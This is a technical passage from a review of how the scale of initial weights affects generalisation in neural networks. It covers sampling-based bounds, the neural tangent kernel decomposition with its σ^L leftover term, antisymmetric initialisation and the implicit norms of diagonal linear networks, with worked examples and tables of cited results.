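The result is useful only if p is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues assume that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. Consider a two-layer network with d inputs, h hidden units, one output and no biases. It computes the same function as a teacher network with h* hidden units if h* of its units copy the teacher's and the rest have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of the remaining units can then take any value, so only dh* + h weights need specific values, and p is at least Q^(−(dh* + h)).

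With 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, a teacher with 5 hidden units and Q = 16, that comes to 1,500 weights out of 101,000. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 42,000 examples are enough, whereas a bound that counted all the weights would require about 2.8 million. The sampling is uniform over weights, but it favours simple functions because many more weight settings produce them.

Buzaglo and colleagues also proved a version for continuous weights, but only for two-layer networks and with the added assumption that the data lie some distance from the teacher's boundaries. In this version they fix the size of the weights, noting that the scale of the output does not affect classification.

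In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extended the theory to ReLU networks of any depth with continuous weights drawn uniformly from [−M, M]. They proved that if a sampled network of width W and depth D fits n examples that a network of width w and depth d could also fit, its error rate is at most about wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. The proof must allow for small changes in every weight, because a random draw has zero probability of copying a continuous weight exactly. They also showed that sampled networks can generalise when some training labels are wrong, though the bound then grows with the number of wrong labels.

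Madhow and Wang's main bound depends only logarithmically on the weight range M. The bound covers regression as well as classification, so it extends the idea that scale matters little for sampled networks to regression, where the simple scaling argument fails. However, it is an upper limit on the error, and the actual error could depend on M in other ways. They describe sampling as an unrealistic way to learn, but useful for isolating what the architecture contributes.

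Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, found that guess and check can fail in matrix factorisation, where a product of several weight matrices must recover an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements. As the matrices become wider, guess and check does no better than chance, although adding more matrices to the product helps. Gradient descent can still succeed, but the guarantee they use for comparison requires very small initial weights, so they prove its advantage over guess and check only for small σ.

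This result is compatible with the other two because the bounds of Buzaglo and colleagues and of Madhow and Wang both grow with the width of the sampled network. For a fixed number of examples, they guarantee nothing once the network is wide enough.

None of the three conflicts with an effect of σ on trained networks. The positive results show that good solutions can make up most of the weight settings that fit the training data, but SGD does not sample those settings at random, and the solution it reaches depends on its initial weights. The evidence on σ conflicts only with the stronger claim that the choice of training procedure hardly matters.

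### Larger training sets

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got past the limits of guess and check by using networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the possible weight settings and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. It estimates how many networks have each combination from these visits. This let them study all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) with up to 600 training images, though the longest run took 645 hours.

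The table gives results for their basic convolutional network. The sampled accuracy is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image.

| Dataset | Training images | Sampled (%) | SGD (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 27.4 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 11.7 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 6.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 56.3 | 24.6 |
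| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 7.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 8.4 |

SGD's advantage over random sampling shrank sharply between 30 and 300 images. The change from 300 to 600 is less clear because it is small compared with the variation between SGD runs. The gap also depends on the optimiser. On MNIST with 600 images, gradient descent on the whole training set beat random sampling by 13.5 points, twice the gap for SGD.

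Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) reached a compatible conclusion in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* by measuring the volumes around trained solutions. With little data, solutions that generalise well exist but fill little of the space, and adding data increases their share.

The experiments by Pakman and colleagues don't test initial scale directly, because networks with weights of ±1 have no adjustable σ. The image-classification experiments found large effects of σ with 50,000 training images, although the results from Pakman and colleagues might suggest that σ matters less with more data, since SGD then has a smaller advantage over randomly sampled networks to lose.

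A remark by Buzaglo and colleagues helps explain how both can be true. When their assumptions hold, the share of fitting networks that generalise badly shrinks exponentially as the training set grows, so a training method that still generalises badly must favour a small and unusual set of solutions. SGD from large weights did about as well as random sampling with 16 training images. It may do considerably worse than random sampling with 50,000, but no current method can sample enough networks that fit that many images to check.

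## Theory of very wide networks: part of the initial function survives training

Comparisons with randomly sampled networks show that SGD reaches some of the networks that fit the training data more often than others. For very wide networks, theorists can work out which one gradient descent reaches. The trained network keeps part of the random function it computed before training, and the size of that part depends steeply on σ.

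### A model with two weights

A linear model with two weights shows how part of the initial function survives training. The model is f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and it is trained on a single input, (1, 0), with target 1. Suppose the true function has weights (1, 0) and training starts from (0.5σ, σ). The second coordinate of the training input is zero, so the gradient for the second weight is always zero. Gradient descent moves the first weight from 0.5σ to 1 and leaves the second at σ.

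On the new input (0.6, 0.8), the correct output is 0.6, but the trained model outputs 0.6 + 0.8σ. Its squared error is 0.64σ², which is 0.0064 for σ = 0.1, 0.64 for σ = 1 and 5.76 for σ = 3, although the training error is zero in all three cases.

The final weights (1, σ) are the sum of (1, 0), the shortest weight vector that fits the training example, and (0, σ), which is left over from the initial weights. Gradient descent doesn't change the second weight because it has no effect on the output for the training example. If we added a second training input, (0, 1), with target 0, gradient descent would correct the second weight too, and the final weights would no longer depend on the starting point.

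### Why a wide network behaves like a linear model

Very wide networks tend towards lazy training. As Zhao explains, each unit contributes so little to the output that moving any one of them has only a small effect on the function. Training can then fit the data by moving every weight very slightly, so a linear approximation holds throughout:

f(x; θ) ≈ f₀(x) + φ(x)·(θ − θ₀).

Here θ₀ is the vector of initial weights, f₀ is the initial function (the one the untrained network computes), and the fixed features φ(x) are the gradient of the output on x with respect to all the weights, evaluated at θ₀.

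The vector φ(x) has the same role here as the input had in the two-weight model. With N training examples, gradient descent can move the weights only along the N vectors φ(x₁), …, φ(x_N). A network with 784 inputs and 4,000 hidden units has about 3.1 million weights, which could move in as many independent directions, but training on 100 images can move them in only 100 of those directions.

The neural tangent kernel is the inner product K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). It measures how much a gradient step on x′ changes the output on x. As the layers get wider, the kernel of a randomly initialised network approaches a function that does not depend on the random draw.

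Unlike the kernel, the initial function stays random as width grows. The usual scaling of the weights keeps its typical size constant, and in the limit it is a draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero, which is a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian (*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, 2026). Two very wide networks with different random seeds therefore have almost the same kernel but unrelated initial functions.

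### The formula for the trained network

Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart (2020), in *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?*, proved a formula for the final output of a wide ReLU network that gradient descent has trained to convergence on squared loss. Let X be the training inputs, Y their targets and m the number of units in each hidden layer. Without biases, the formula is equivalent to

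f(x) = K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹Y + [f₀(x) − K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹f₀(X)] + O(1/√m).

K(X, X) is the N × N matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and each training input.

The first term is the minimum-norm interpolator, the function with the smallest norm under the kernel among all functions that fit the targets exactly. It is also the function that gradient descent would reach if the initial function were zero everywhere.

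The term in square brackets is the leftover initial function. It equals f₀ minus its kernel reconstruction, which uses only the values of f₀ on the training inputs. The reconstruction is exact on those inputs, so the leftover is zero there and doesn't affect training error. In the two-weight model, f₀ is 1.1σ on the test input and 0.5σ on the training input. The kernel is the ordinary inner product, so the reconstruction on the test input is 0.6 × 0.5σ = 0.3σ, and the leftover is 0.8σ, as before.

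The last term is the error from treating the network as linear, which shrinks as the network gets wider.

In *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) derived the same decomposition from a different starting point. They showed that, in this regime, gradient descent finds the weights closest to θ₀ that fit the data. The resulting function is the closest to f₀, under the kernel norm, among functions that fit the data.

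Their result also shows that many regression losses besides squared loss lead to the same final function. They checked this by training a network with two hidden layers of 500 units on four points from a sine curve, once with squared errors and once with fourth powers of the errors. The two trained networks gave almost the same output at all 500 test points. Mehta and colleagues attributed much of the harm from large σ to the way each loss responds to large outputs, but in very wide networks large σ does harm even though the choice among these losses doesn't change the final function.

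### Why the leftover grows as σ^L

In the analysis by Nonnenmacher and colleagues, σ multiplies the initial weights of every layer, and the weights between hidden layers have standard deviation σ/√m. The He rule corresponds to σ = √2 for those layers. A ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases is homogeneous, so f₀ is proportional to σ^L.

Increasing σ also scales up the kernel, but by the same factor everywhere, so the factor cancels between K(x, X) and K(X, X)⁻¹. The minimum-norm interpolator is therefore the same at every σ. The leftover is proportional to σ^L, so its contribution to squared test error is proportional to σ^(2L). Doubling σ multiplies that contribution by 16 in a two-layer network, by 64 in a three-layer network and by 1,024 in a five-layer network.

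The exponent assumes that all layers are scaled together. Mehta and colleagues scaled only the first layer of a two-layer network, so the initial function grew in proportion to σ instead of σ², and the kernel also changed shape.

Nonnenmacher and colleagues turned the scaling into two bounds. Let E be the trained network's loss on a fixed test set (half the mean squared error) and E_int the loss of the minimum-norm interpolator. Then, with high probability,

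√E ≥ σ^L J − √E_int − O(1/√m)

√E ≤ √E_int + O(σ^L) + O(1/√m),

where J measures the size of the leftover on the test set at σ = 1 and is positive with probability one. Both bounds follow from the triangle inequality. The leftover moves the network's outputs away from the interpolator's, so a leftover much larger than the interpolator's own error must produce a large test error.

The lower bound guarantees harm only when σ is large enough for σ^L J to exceed √E_int. At small σ, the upper bound on test error falls to about the interpolator's test error, and lowering σ further gains nothing. This may partly explain why Mehta and colleagues found a "sweet spot" below which a smaller σ no longer helped, although their networks were much narrower relative to the size of their training sets.

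The bounds require squared loss, a small learning rate, inputs of length at most 1 and no two training inputs that are multiples of each other. They also require the width to exceed some polynomial in several quantities, including the number of training examples and 1/σ. The proof does not work out that polynomial, so the bounds can't be used to check whether a particular network is wide enough. Because the required width grows as σ shrinks, the bounds do not cover a network of fixed width as σ goes to zero.

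The σ^L bounds also require the initial biases to be zero. For random biases with the same scale as the weights, Nonnenmacher and colleagues give the same bounds with σ in place of σ^L. This rate is most accurate for small σ, because their estimate of the mean square initial output with random biases is a sum of powers from σ² to σ^(2L), and the highest power dominates when σ is large.

### Tests of the σ^L law

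Nonnenmacher and colleagues tested the law on the MNIST digits 0 and 1, with 100 training examples so that the networks would be extremely overparameterised. They used a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units and a three-layer network with 2,000 units in each hidden layer. At each σ, they trained ten networks from different random seeds until the training loss fell below 10⁻⁵, then measured the loss on 100 test images. They chose this threshold because further training did not change the test error much.

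At small σ, the trained networks had about the same test error as the minimum-norm interpolator. At larger σ, the error rose roughly as σ^(2L), more steeply for the three-layer network. The networks stayed close to their linear approximations, as the theory requires. The pattern on Fashion-MNIST was almost the same, but with higher test errors.

These experiments support the formula under conditions chosen to suit it. To test the effect more broadly, Nonnenmacher and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, to separate airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, and repeated the MNIST task with cross-entropy loss. In both cases σ still affected test performance at a training loss of 10⁻⁵, but they describe these effects only as comparable and do not report that the σ^(2L) law held.

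The law describes squared error, which can rise while accuracy stays the same. If the two classes have targets 0 and 1 and the interpolator outputs 0.9 on an image of the second class, a leftover of −0.3 makes the output 0.6. The squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.16, but the prediction is still correct. A leftover of −0.5 would make the output 0.4 and the prediction wrong. Test accuracy may therefore stay flat over a range of σ and then fall quickly.

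The effect of a very large σ depends on the loss. Under squared loss, the targets stay the same size while the leftover grows, so the leftover eventually becomes much larger than what the network has learned. Under cross-entropy, a wrong class with a large lead needs a large correction before the network classifies the image correctly, so the learned part of the output has to grow along with the initial outputs. This may help explain why the accuracy of ReLU networks levelled off in the experiments by Mehta and colleagues instead of falling to chance. The formula does not cover cross-entropy, because it assumes that the weights barely move. Yaoyu Zhang and colleagues point out that this is incompatible with cross-entropy, which reaches zero only as the weights grow without limit.

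### Differences between random seeds

The part of the initial function that survives training differs between random seeds, so it also makes trained networks give different outputs on the same input. If we start the two-weight model from (−0.5σ, −σ) instead of (0.5σ, σ), it outputs 0.6 − 0.8σ on the test input instead of 0.6 + 0.8σ. Both models have a squared error of 0.64σ², but their outputs average to the correct value, 0.6.

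Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, calculated the mean and variance of the trained network's output over random seeds. In an infinitely wide network, the mean output is the minimum-norm interpolator, and all the variance comes from the part of the initial function that survives training. In a ReLU network without biases, that part is proportional to σ^L, so the variance is proportional to σ^(2L).

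Networks of finite width have a second source of variance, because their kernels differ slightly from seed to seed. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this variance shrinks in proportion to 1/width, and confirmed the rate with ensembles of 100 linearised networks trained on parts of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Widening a network therefore makes its kernel more predictable but doesn't remove the part of the initial function that survives training.

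Yaoyu Zhang and colleagues proved that when the random initial function has mean zero, the expected squared test error equals the error of a network that starts from zero output plus the mean square of the leftover initial function. The cross term disappears because the leftover averages to zero. A random start therefore can't improve the expected squared error in this regime, although some random seeds can improve an individual network.

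The part of the initial function that survives training adds to the expected squared error. Averaging the outputs of n independently initialised networks divides this added error by n. Experimenters usually average test errors over seeds instead, which gives a more reliable estimate of the added error but does not reduce it.

*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (Geiger, Jacot and colleagues, 2019) argues that classification error also rises with the square of the differences between networks trained from different seeds, so averaging n networks should reduce the excess error in proportion to 1/n. Geiger and colleagues trained networks to separate odd from even MNIST digits, using 10,000 images reduced to ten numbers each. Beyond the width at which single networks could fit the data, their test error fell slowly as width increased, while the test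 error of an average of 20 networks was nearly flat. Geiger and colleagues did not vary σ, and they attribute the dependence on width to differences between kernels. Their experiment shows that averaging reduces the total variance between seeds, but it does not isolate the variance due to the part of the initial function that survives training.

Averaging the outputs of ten independently initialized networks reduces the contribution of the surviving initial function to squared error by a factor of ten, but it requires training all ten. By the σ^(2L) law, a single network gets the same reduction when σ is lowered by a factor of 10^(1/(2L)), which is 1.78 for two layers and 1.26 for five.

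### Ways to remove the leftover

Yaoyu Zhang and colleagues proposed antisymmetric initialisation, which makes the initial function exactly zero whatever the value of σ. It uses two copies of the network with identical starting weights and takes the difference between their outputs:

g(x) = [f(x; θ) − f(x; θ′)]/√2, with θ = θ′ at the start.

The two copies' outputs cancel at first, but gradient descent moves their weights in opposite directions, so training can still change the combined output. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so the combined network has the same kernel as the original. In the linear regime, the combined network therefore converges to the minimum-norm interpolator.

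An older method, the "doubling trick", duplicates only the last hidden layer and gives the copies opposite output weights. This also makes the initial output zero, but Yaoyu Zhang and colleagues showed that it changes the kernel of a deeper network. The last two layers contribute twice as much to the kernel, and the earlier layers contribute nothing because their gradients through the two copies cancel.

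One experiment compared ordinary and antisymmetric initialisation on Boston house prices, with 400 training and 106 test examples. The network had 100,000 hidden units and initial weights five times the Glorot scale. The decomposition accurately predicted the ordinary network's outputs on the test set. With antisymmetric initialisation, the test loss was much lower and the training loss fell faster.

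A second test used a more ordinary network, with four hidden layers of 400 units, trained on MNIST with cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimiser. Antisymmetric initialisation again improved generalisation, and both training and test accuracy passed 90% after one epoch. Much of that advantage comes early because ordinary training also gradually removes part of the initial function, so accuracy after one epoch doesn't show how much difference remains once both networks fit every training image.

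Subtracting the initial output is a simpler alternative. We keep a frozen copy of the untrained network and train f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀) to match the targets. The difference starts at zero and has the same gradients as the original network, so its kernel is unchanged. This adds no trainable weights, but the frozen copy must stay in memory and process every input.

Both methods remove the initial function without making the weights smaller, so they could help separate the two effects of raising σ, which are a larger initial function and smaller relative changes in the weights. Only the second effect remains with antisymmetric initialisation. If a large σ still hurts test accuracy there, the cause is not the part of the initial function that survives training.

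Many theoretical papers set the initial function to zero to simplify the analysis. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) uses antisymmetric initialisation to simplify parts of its presentation. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a symmetric initialisation for its main results and treats the standard Gaussian one separately. Guarantees proved for a zero initial function do not automatically apply to networks that start from ordinary random weights.

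Nonnenmacher and colleagues prefer to lower σ because antisymmetric initialisation doubles the size of the network. They train a network at a standard scale, then reduce σ by several tens of per cent and train again from the same random draw. They compare the two networks on a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training). If the validation loss has fallen by a significant margin, they reduce σ again. They stop when the loss no longer falls or training becomes impractically slow, and keep the network with the lowest validation loss.

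This procedure needs several training runs but no knowledge of the kernel. It would also work if a smaller σ helped for some other reason, such as better features, so its success would not show that the leftover part of the initial function had been the problem.

### Why rapid oscillations survive training

The formula gives the size of the leftover, and frequency analysis helps explain which parts of the initial function it contains. Any reasonably well-behaved function is a sum of waves, and the high-frequency ones change quickly between nearby inputs. A few training points can determine a slow wave but not a fast one, which can rise and fall many times between them. Yaoyu Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the leftover to consist mainly of the high frequencies in f₀. When they trained a very wide network on ten points from a sine curve, starting at ten times the Glorot scale, its output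 passed through the points but fluctuated between them. With antisymmetric initialisation, the output curve was much flatter.

Ramasinghe, Mac Donald and colleagues (2023), in *How Much does Initialization Affect Generalization?*, proved a related result that doesn't require a wide network. For any model with differentiable parameters trained by very small gradient steps, the rate at which a frequency component changes goes to zero as the frequency increases. Very high frequencies in the initial function therefore change very slowly and tend to remain after training.

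The theorem gives no threshold for how high a frequency must be, and that threshold depends on the architecture. It also bounds only the rate of change at a given moment, so small changes could still add up over a long training run.

In one experiment, Ramasinghe and colleagues trained four-layer networks on widely spaced points from a slow sine wave. A ReLU network with Glorot initialisation recovered the slow wave. They then pretrained a ReLU network on a wave ten times as fast before training it on the same points. This network fitted the points but kept the fast wave.

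The scale of the initial weights was changed only in networks with Gaussian activations, whose units apply a bell-shaped function to their summed inputs. With Glorot initialisation, such a network fitted the points with a jagged curve. With initial weights drawn from N(0, 0.03), it recovered the smooth wave. If 0.03 is the standard deviation, it is about half the Glorot value for layers of 256 units.

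The effect of σ depends on the activation function. In a ReLU network without biases, raising σ multiplies the amplitude of every frequency in f₀ by the same factor, so high frequencies stay the same size relative to the rest. In a network with sine or Gaussian units, larger first-layer weights make each unit vary faster, so raising σ shifts f₀ to higher frequencies. This agrees with the finding by Mehta and colleagues that sine networks lost far more test accuracy than ReLU networks.

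Ramasinghe and colleagues also tested nine image classifiers, this time raising the initial frequencies by pretraining on random labels instead of changing σ. They then trained on the correct labels until training accuracy reached 100%. Compared with starting from ordinary random weights, pretraining lowered CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 82.4% to 69.0% for ResNet-18 and from 86.7% to 49.3% for ConvMixer, but only from 86.7% to 80.9% for DenseNet.

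Ramasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on random labels could do harm in other ways. To check this, they pretrained two of the networks with a fixed swap of labels. Test accuracy returned to about its usual level (82.9% for ResNet-18 and 85.3% for ConvMixer), so changing the labels partway through training is not harmful in itself. The image results are consistent with the frequency account but are not direct evidence about the scale of random weights.

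Starting with low frequencies does not guarantee a smooth fit. Ramasinghe and colleagues pretrained a Gaussian-activation network on a constant function, which left it with almost no high frequencies, but it still fitted sparse points with a jagged curve. Its high frequencies trained too quickly relative to its low ones, so training added oscillations.

### Where the theory stops

The kernel formula assumes that the features φ(x) stay fixed. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) calls the absence of feature learning a key limitation of the kernel regime, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that practical networks often operate far from this regime. In those networks, the kernel changes during training to suit the task, which can greatly reduce the number of examples they need.

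In the formula, σ affects test error only through the part of the initial function that survives training, because the minimum-norm interpolator is the same at every σ. If a large σ also harms a network by preventing it from learning useful features, the formula cannot account for that harm.

Nonnenmacher and colleagues suggest a partial extension. If the features change mainly early in training, we can apply the linear approximation once they have settled. The part of the function that survives training then comes from the partly trained network instead of the random one, and two networks that differ at that point will generally end at different solutions. The extension does not predict how σ affects the early phase, and Nonnenmacher and colleagues do not settle how the learned features contribute to the final difference.

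*On the Impacts of the Random Initialization* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2024) gives another reason to doubt that the kernel theory fully describes practical networks. It proves that a very wide network with an ordinary random start has a squared error of at least order n^(−3/(d+3)), where n is the number of training examples and d the number of input values. This holds even if the target function is smooth and training stops at the best moment, because the initial function is too rough for the kernel to reconstruct efficiently from examples. Starting from zero output avoids the problem.

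Halving this lower limit takes about 20 times as much data when d = 10 and about 20 billion times as much when d = 100. Chen and colleagues conclude that kernel theory may not fully explain why neural networks perform so well. Their theorem assumes that inputs fill a region of d-dimensional space. Photographs probably occupy a much smaller set, so the limit could be less severe for real images.

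## Theory of small solvable models: initial scale decides which norm is minimised

In the theory of very wide networks, σ matters only through the part of the initial function that remains after training. In some models small enough to solve exactly, the initial function is zero, but the size of the starting weights still determines which interpolating solution training reaches, because it changes the norm that training minimises.

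### The diagonal linear network

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a model called the diagonal linear network. Its output is a linear function of the input, w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, but each effective weight is a difference of two squares:

w_i = u_i² − v_i².

Gradient descent adjusts the u's and v's, which all start at the same value α, the initial scale for every layer. Every w_i therefore starts at zero, whatever α is.

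The model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network in which each input feeds its own hidden units. Each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are equal, so their product is a square. The v's allow negative coefficients, which squares alone cannot produce. Like a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the model is homogeneous.

An ordinary linear model trained from zero always ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). Squaring the parameters changes this because the gradient with respect to u_i is then proportional to u_i, so a weight that has already grown grows faster.

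### Solving the model for one training example

Suppose there is one training input x with label y, and the loss is ½(w·x − y)². Let r = w·x − y be the current error. For very small gradient steps, the weights follow

du_i/dt = −2r x_i u_i  and  dv_i/dt = 2r x_i v_i.

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. If R is the integral of r over the whole of training, the final values are

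u_i = α e^(−2R x_i)  and  v_i = α e^(2R x_i).

Squaring both, subtracting and writing c for −4R gives

w_i = α²(e^(c x_i) − e^(−c x_i)) = 2α² sinh(c x_i).

The only unknown is c, which we can find by setting w·x equal to y. This gives us the endpoint without simulating the training.

The function sinh(z) is close to z when z is small and grows exponentially when z is large. If α is large, a small c is enough to fit the label, so w is nearly proportional to x, as in the minimum-L2 solution. If α is small, c has to be large, and the coordinate with the largest input outgrows the rest.

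### A worked example

Let x = (1, 2) and y = 2, so every interpolating solution satisfies w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. The solution with the smallest L2 norm is (0.4, 0.8), and the one with the smallest L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) is (0, 1). The table shows the weights at the end of training for three values of α, and their squared distance from two possible sets of true weights. This squared distance is the expected squared test error if the coordinates of new inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one.

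| α | Final weights | Test error if the truth is (0, 1) | Test error if the truth is (0.4, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.39, 0.80) | 0.19 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | (0.10, 0.95) | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 0.995) | 0.0001 | 0.19 |

At α = 0.01, u₂ has to grow by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to about 1. The first input is half as large as the second, so u₁ grows by only the square root of that factor, from 0.01 to 0.1. This makes u₂² about 1 and u₁² about 0.01. At α = 1, u₂ grows by a factor of only 1.22 and u₁ by 1.10, so they stay close in size.

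All three solutions and both possible targets fit the training example exactly. Small α gives lower test error if the target is (0, 1), and large α does if it is (0.4, 0.8). A small initial scale therefore helps when the target is sparse, meaning that only a few of its weights are nonzero, but not for every target.

### The norm that training minimises

With several training examples, the same derivation holds if we replace c·x_i by a weighted sum of the examples' i-th coordinates. For a single example, we can rearrange the formula as

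arcsinh(w_i / 2α²) = c x_i.

This is the condition for minimising a function whose derivative with respect to w_i is arcsinh(w_i / 2α²), subject to fitting the data. Integrating that derivative gives the function itself:

Q_α(w) = α² Σ q(w_i/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

Woodworth and colleagues proved that, for any training data and any positive α, if training with very small steps reaches zero error, it ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest Q_α. When the weights are much smaller than α², q(z) is close to z²/4, and minimising Q_α is nearly the same as minimising the L2 norm. When the weights are much larger than α², q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, and Q_α approaches a multiple of the L1 norm. Whether α is small therefore depends on how large the weights must be to fit the labels.

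A moderately large α is enough to get close to the L2 solution, but some problems need an exponentially small α to get close to the L1 solution. For instance, if we change the training input to (1, 1.1) and the label to 1.1, the L1 solution is still (0, 1), but the two coordinates now grow at almost the same rate, and α = 0.01 gives (0.32, 0.71). We would need α ≈ 10⁻¹¹ to bring the first coordinate below 1% of the second.

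Woodworth and colleagues also found that distance from the starting values does not fully explain which solution gradient descent reaches in this model. In a wide network under lazy training, gradient descent finds the interpolating weights closest to their starting values. Here, as α falls, the closest interpolating u's and v's would approach the L1 solution much sooner than gradient descent does.

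The choice of norm can determine whether a model generalises. If r of the d true weights are non-zero and the inputs are Gaussian, the L1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to generalise, while the L2 solution needs on the order of d. With r = 5 and d = 1,000, that is about 35 examples against 1,000, ignoring constants. In simulations with barely enough examples for the L1 solution, α had to be extremely small for the model to generalise. With slightly more examples, a much larger α worked.

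### Depth, width and low-rank matrices

A deeper version of the model has w_i = u_i^D − v_i^D, where D is the number of layers. Under squared loss it has the same L1 and L2 limits. For D of 3 or more, however, the α needed to get close to the L1 solution shrinks only as a power of the desired accuracy, rather than exponentially. Deeper models therefore tend toward sparse solutions at more ordinary initial scales.

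Matrix factorisation extends the model from weight vectors to matrices, and guess and check can fail for it. Training fits a product UVᵀ, where U and V each have k columns, to the known entries of a matrix. Low rank replaces sparsity, the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values) replaces the L1 norm, and the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) replaces the L2 norm.

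Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent from very small weights finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the data. Li, Luo and Lyu later gave counterexamples and argued that training raises the rank step by step until the matrix fits the data. Under both accounts, training from small initial weights tends to produce low-rank matrices. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) lists several later papers with rigorous guarantees for particular factorisation problems.

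Width matters here as well as initial scale. Woodworth and colleagues drew the entries of U and V from a Gaussian with standard deviation α and showed that, for a special class of measurements, multiplying the width k by four has the same effect on the norm as doubling α. They then tried to complete a rank-one 10 × 10 matrix from 60 of its entries, a case their theorem does not cover. When α²k was well below 1, training recovered a matrix with nearly the smallest nuclear norm. When α²k was well above 1, the unobserved entries hardly moved from their random starting values. UVᵀ does not start at zero in this experiment, so part of the initial function remains after training, as it does in very wide networks.

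### Layers with different starting scales

The original model gives both layers the same starting weights. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, solved a version in which the layers have separate weights. Suppose that every first-layer weight starts at size a and every second-layer weight at size b, with positive and negative paths that cancel. Training then minimises the same function Q_α as before, with

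α² = (a² + b²)/2.

The relevant initial scale is therefore the root mean square of a and b, not their product. If a = 1 and b = 0.01, the product is the same as when both layers start at 0.1, but training behaves as if both had started at 0.71. Shrinking only one layer makes each path's initial output small but does not produce the preference for sparse solutions.

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a minimal model exactly and found that linear networks learn features rapidly only when their layers start out balanced. In nonlinear networks, however, an imbalance that makes the earlier layers learn faster can speed up feature learning. In a two-layer network, this means starting with small weights in the first layer and large weights in the second, because the first layer's gradient is proportional to the second layer's weights. Mehta and colleagues created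 the opposite imbalance when they raised σ in the first layer only, so this result supports the idea that slow learning in that layer caused part of the harm they measured.

In a diagonal linear network, the balance between layers does not change the solution to the first task as long as a² + b² stays the same. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) showed that this balance does change what the network learns from a second task. After the first task, the input coordinates that mattered in it have larger first-layer weights, so the norm for the second task penalises them less. A smaller starting scale in the first layer let the network both reuse these features and keep refining them, which helped when the second task needed only some of them. The same starting scales also affected generalisation in residual networks trained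 on images and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

### Sparser solutions take longer to reach

Starting near zero slows early training, because a weight that grows in proportion to its size barely moves at first. In *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) calculated the whole course of training for random inputs, in the limit where the numbers of examples and weights grow together. For small α, the loss stays flat at first and then falls as the network learns the target's coordinates one by one, over a time proportional to log(1/α). Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore makes this stage roughly three times as long.

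A smaller α also slows the end of training. With fewer examples than weights and no weight decay, the loss eventually falls as e^(−2γt), and Nishiyama and Imaizumi found that γ decreases as α decreases. For sparse targets, the values of α that give the lowest test error therefore take the longest to fit the data. The derivation uses methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations with 500 weights agreed with it closely. On gene-expression data with 100 samples and 200 features, the theory predicted test error accurately but not training speed, though training was still slower with smaller α.

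This trade-off is another reason why comparisons after a fixed number of steps can put small initial weights at a disadvantage. SGD complicates these comparisons further because its gradient noise can act like a smaller α in these models.

When the initial weights are small, deeper networks stay near zero for much longer. Kumar and Haupt describe a result for homogeneous networks with L layers in which the weights stay near zero for a time of order 1/α^(L−2) when L is greater than 2. In a five-layer network, making the initial weights ten times smaller would therefore make this period about 1,000 times longer. With more layers, α does not need to be as small to produce a sparse solution, but reducing it adds more training time.

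### Classification: when the initial scale stops mattering

Under squared loss, the effect of α is permanent, because the weights stop moving once they fit the labels. Under cross-entropy loss, the weights keep growing and eventually become large compared with any starting value. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) calculates how long this takes in a diagonal linear network. It uses the exponential loss e^(−y f(x)), which behaves like cross-entropy once the examples are well classified.

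A network with a large initial scale α begins in the lazy regime. It first approaches the classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin relative to its L2 norm, then later moves towards the one with the widest margin relative to its L1 norm. A network with a small α moves more directly towards the L1 classifier.

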